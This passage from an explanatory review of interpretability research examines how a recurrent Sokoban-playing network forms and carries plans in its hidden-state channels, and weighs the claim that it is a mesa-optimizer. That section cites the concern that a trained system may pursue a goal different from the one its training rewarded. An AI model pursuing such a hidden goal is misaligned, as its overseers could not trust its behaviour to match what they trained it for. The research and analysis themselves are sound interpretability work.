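The top two figures are the least informative because their channels come just before the output and hold little more than the chosen move. The single channels did much better than the probe for agent movement but only slightly better for box movement, where the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probes also read every channel at the same square, which may have made them less accurate because most of the network's channels are shifted.

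The 53.2% for agent movement is partly due to the test including moves where the agent was pushing a box. The agent channels determine the move only when the agent isn't pushing one.

The mechanism predicts that the network will take whichever of two routes connects first, even if it is the longer one. This is unexpected because the network usually takes the shorter route, which might suggest that it compares lengths. To test the prediction, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, and set the hidden state so that each path was drawn except for its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The result is striking, but it comes from a single handmade level.

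The mechanism also explains a failure on larger boards. To run the network on them, researchers replaced its dense layers, which accept only 10×10 maps, with a probe that reads the next move. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 15×15 squares, but no larger. The channels showed paths fading as they grew longer, as one might expect from kernels trained only on short paths. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. On a 40×40 level, multiplying them by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while values elsewhere changed chaotically.

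### The plan is mostly not in the memory cells

When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the hidden state with its average value at the start of each step, the network could not solve any level. Doing the same to the old cell state reduced the share of levels solved by only 21%, and doing it to the forget gate reduced the share by less than 3%. Bush and colleagues had placed their probes in the cell state, where one would expect to find long-term information based on an LSTM's equations.

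The network carries its plan from one step to the next in the hidden state, probably because only the hidden state passes through the kernels, and a growing path has to move from square to square. The cell state changes one position at a time, so a value stored there can fade or persist but can't move to the next square. The cell state does contain much the same information, and Bush and colleagues' interventions on it worked. But the usual interpretation, that the cell state is the memory and the hidden state is its output, would have been a poor guide to where this network carries its plan.

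This network's output gate is also unusual. It uses tanh instead of σ, so it can be negative, and it carries part of the plan. A rule for tracing evidence that assigns none to gates, like the one Arras and colleagues prefer, would miss that part.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. Besides the 21 channels without a label, they list two kinds of behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, which shortens its walk, and they don't know what triggers the switch. A small difference that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network chooses.

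The labels fit the channels imperfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from 17 features, including the positions of boxes and targets and the future moves in every direction. The correlation averaged 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels, against 0.40 for channels with no label. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variance. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't represent a path that is growing or one that the network has rejected. That is reasonable, but it also means that knowing the final route isn't enough to predict the channels' values in detail.

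The clear extension patterns appear in averages over many kernels. Many individual box-down kernels have the ideal pattern, but most have a variation on it, often the same pattern shifted or with an extra square or two.

The general design recurs in four other networks trained from different starting weights. An automatic procedure found between 28 and 36 plan-related channels in each, compared with 38 in the original, though its labels agreed only moderately with those made by hand. All four networks had the extension kernels, and most had the mutual suppression between directions.

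The researchers who labeled the channels also judged whether the labels fit, and nobody has tested whether other people can use the channels. A new reader shown one well-chosen box channel, corrected for its shift, could probably follow the arrows. Working from all 59 path channels would be much harder, because they differ in sign and time horizon and their maps change three times before each move. In a fair test, readers would predict the agent's route from the channels, including in levels that the network fails to solve.

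### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal search. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because such a system might pursue a goal different from the one its training rewarded.

The claim is based on the network's planning process and on something that resembles a measure of value. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones. These values spread along the possible paths, and the network selects the strongest path. This measure differs slightly from the training reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but a path's strength doesn't fall with its length. The network tends to select short routes only because they usually connect first.

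In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each, and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The mechanism found later answers part of this objection, because the network holds rival paths at the same time and one displaces the other. But the strength of a path poorly predicts how good its outcome will be, as the choice of the 13-square route shows. Whether the network searches therefore depends on how strictly one defines evaluating a plan.

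The same group's post *Pacing Outside the Box* had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer, but cautioned that it may not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work in the same line of research, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls this network technically a learned optimizer, but one whose range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable systems.

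The interventions show convincingly that the Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them. There is less evidence that it has a goal separate from its planning machinery, since "push boxes onto targets" seems to be built into the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets. The case for a separate goal would be stronger if researchers could change which objects start the paths and the rest of the network then planned just as competently for the new goal.

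### How much the grid helps

Sokoban suits this kind of interpretation unusually well. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, each square of the board is a single coloured pixel, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a box from different angles. Every move shifts something by one square, which is also as far as a 3×3 kernel reaches. Both the rules and a kernel's weights are the same everywhere on the board. A kernel that copies a value one square to the right is therefore a fair description of pushing a box to the right.

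The network also has 96 channels, many more than the 16 combinations of four directions, two kinds of mover and two time horizons. It can use several channels for the same direction, so it has less need to store unrelated things in one channel than an image classifier that must represent thousands of concepts.

The grid may matter more than the LSTM. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet to play Sokoban. The ResNet has convolutional maps but no memory from one move to the next, so it works out its plan afresh at every move. It solves fewer levels than DRC(3,3), but a probe predicted its box moves with a score of 84.5 out of 100, close to the 86.4 for DRC(3,3), although they tested the two on different sets of levels. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another ResNet, and in a DRC agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, which is also a grid game.

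Guez and colleagues also trained DRC agents on five Atari games and achieved record scores on three. Many Atari games have objects of different sizes that move at different speeds and don't line up with the positions of a feature map. Looking for path channels in those agents would be a much better test of whether a network's plan stays readable without a matching grid.
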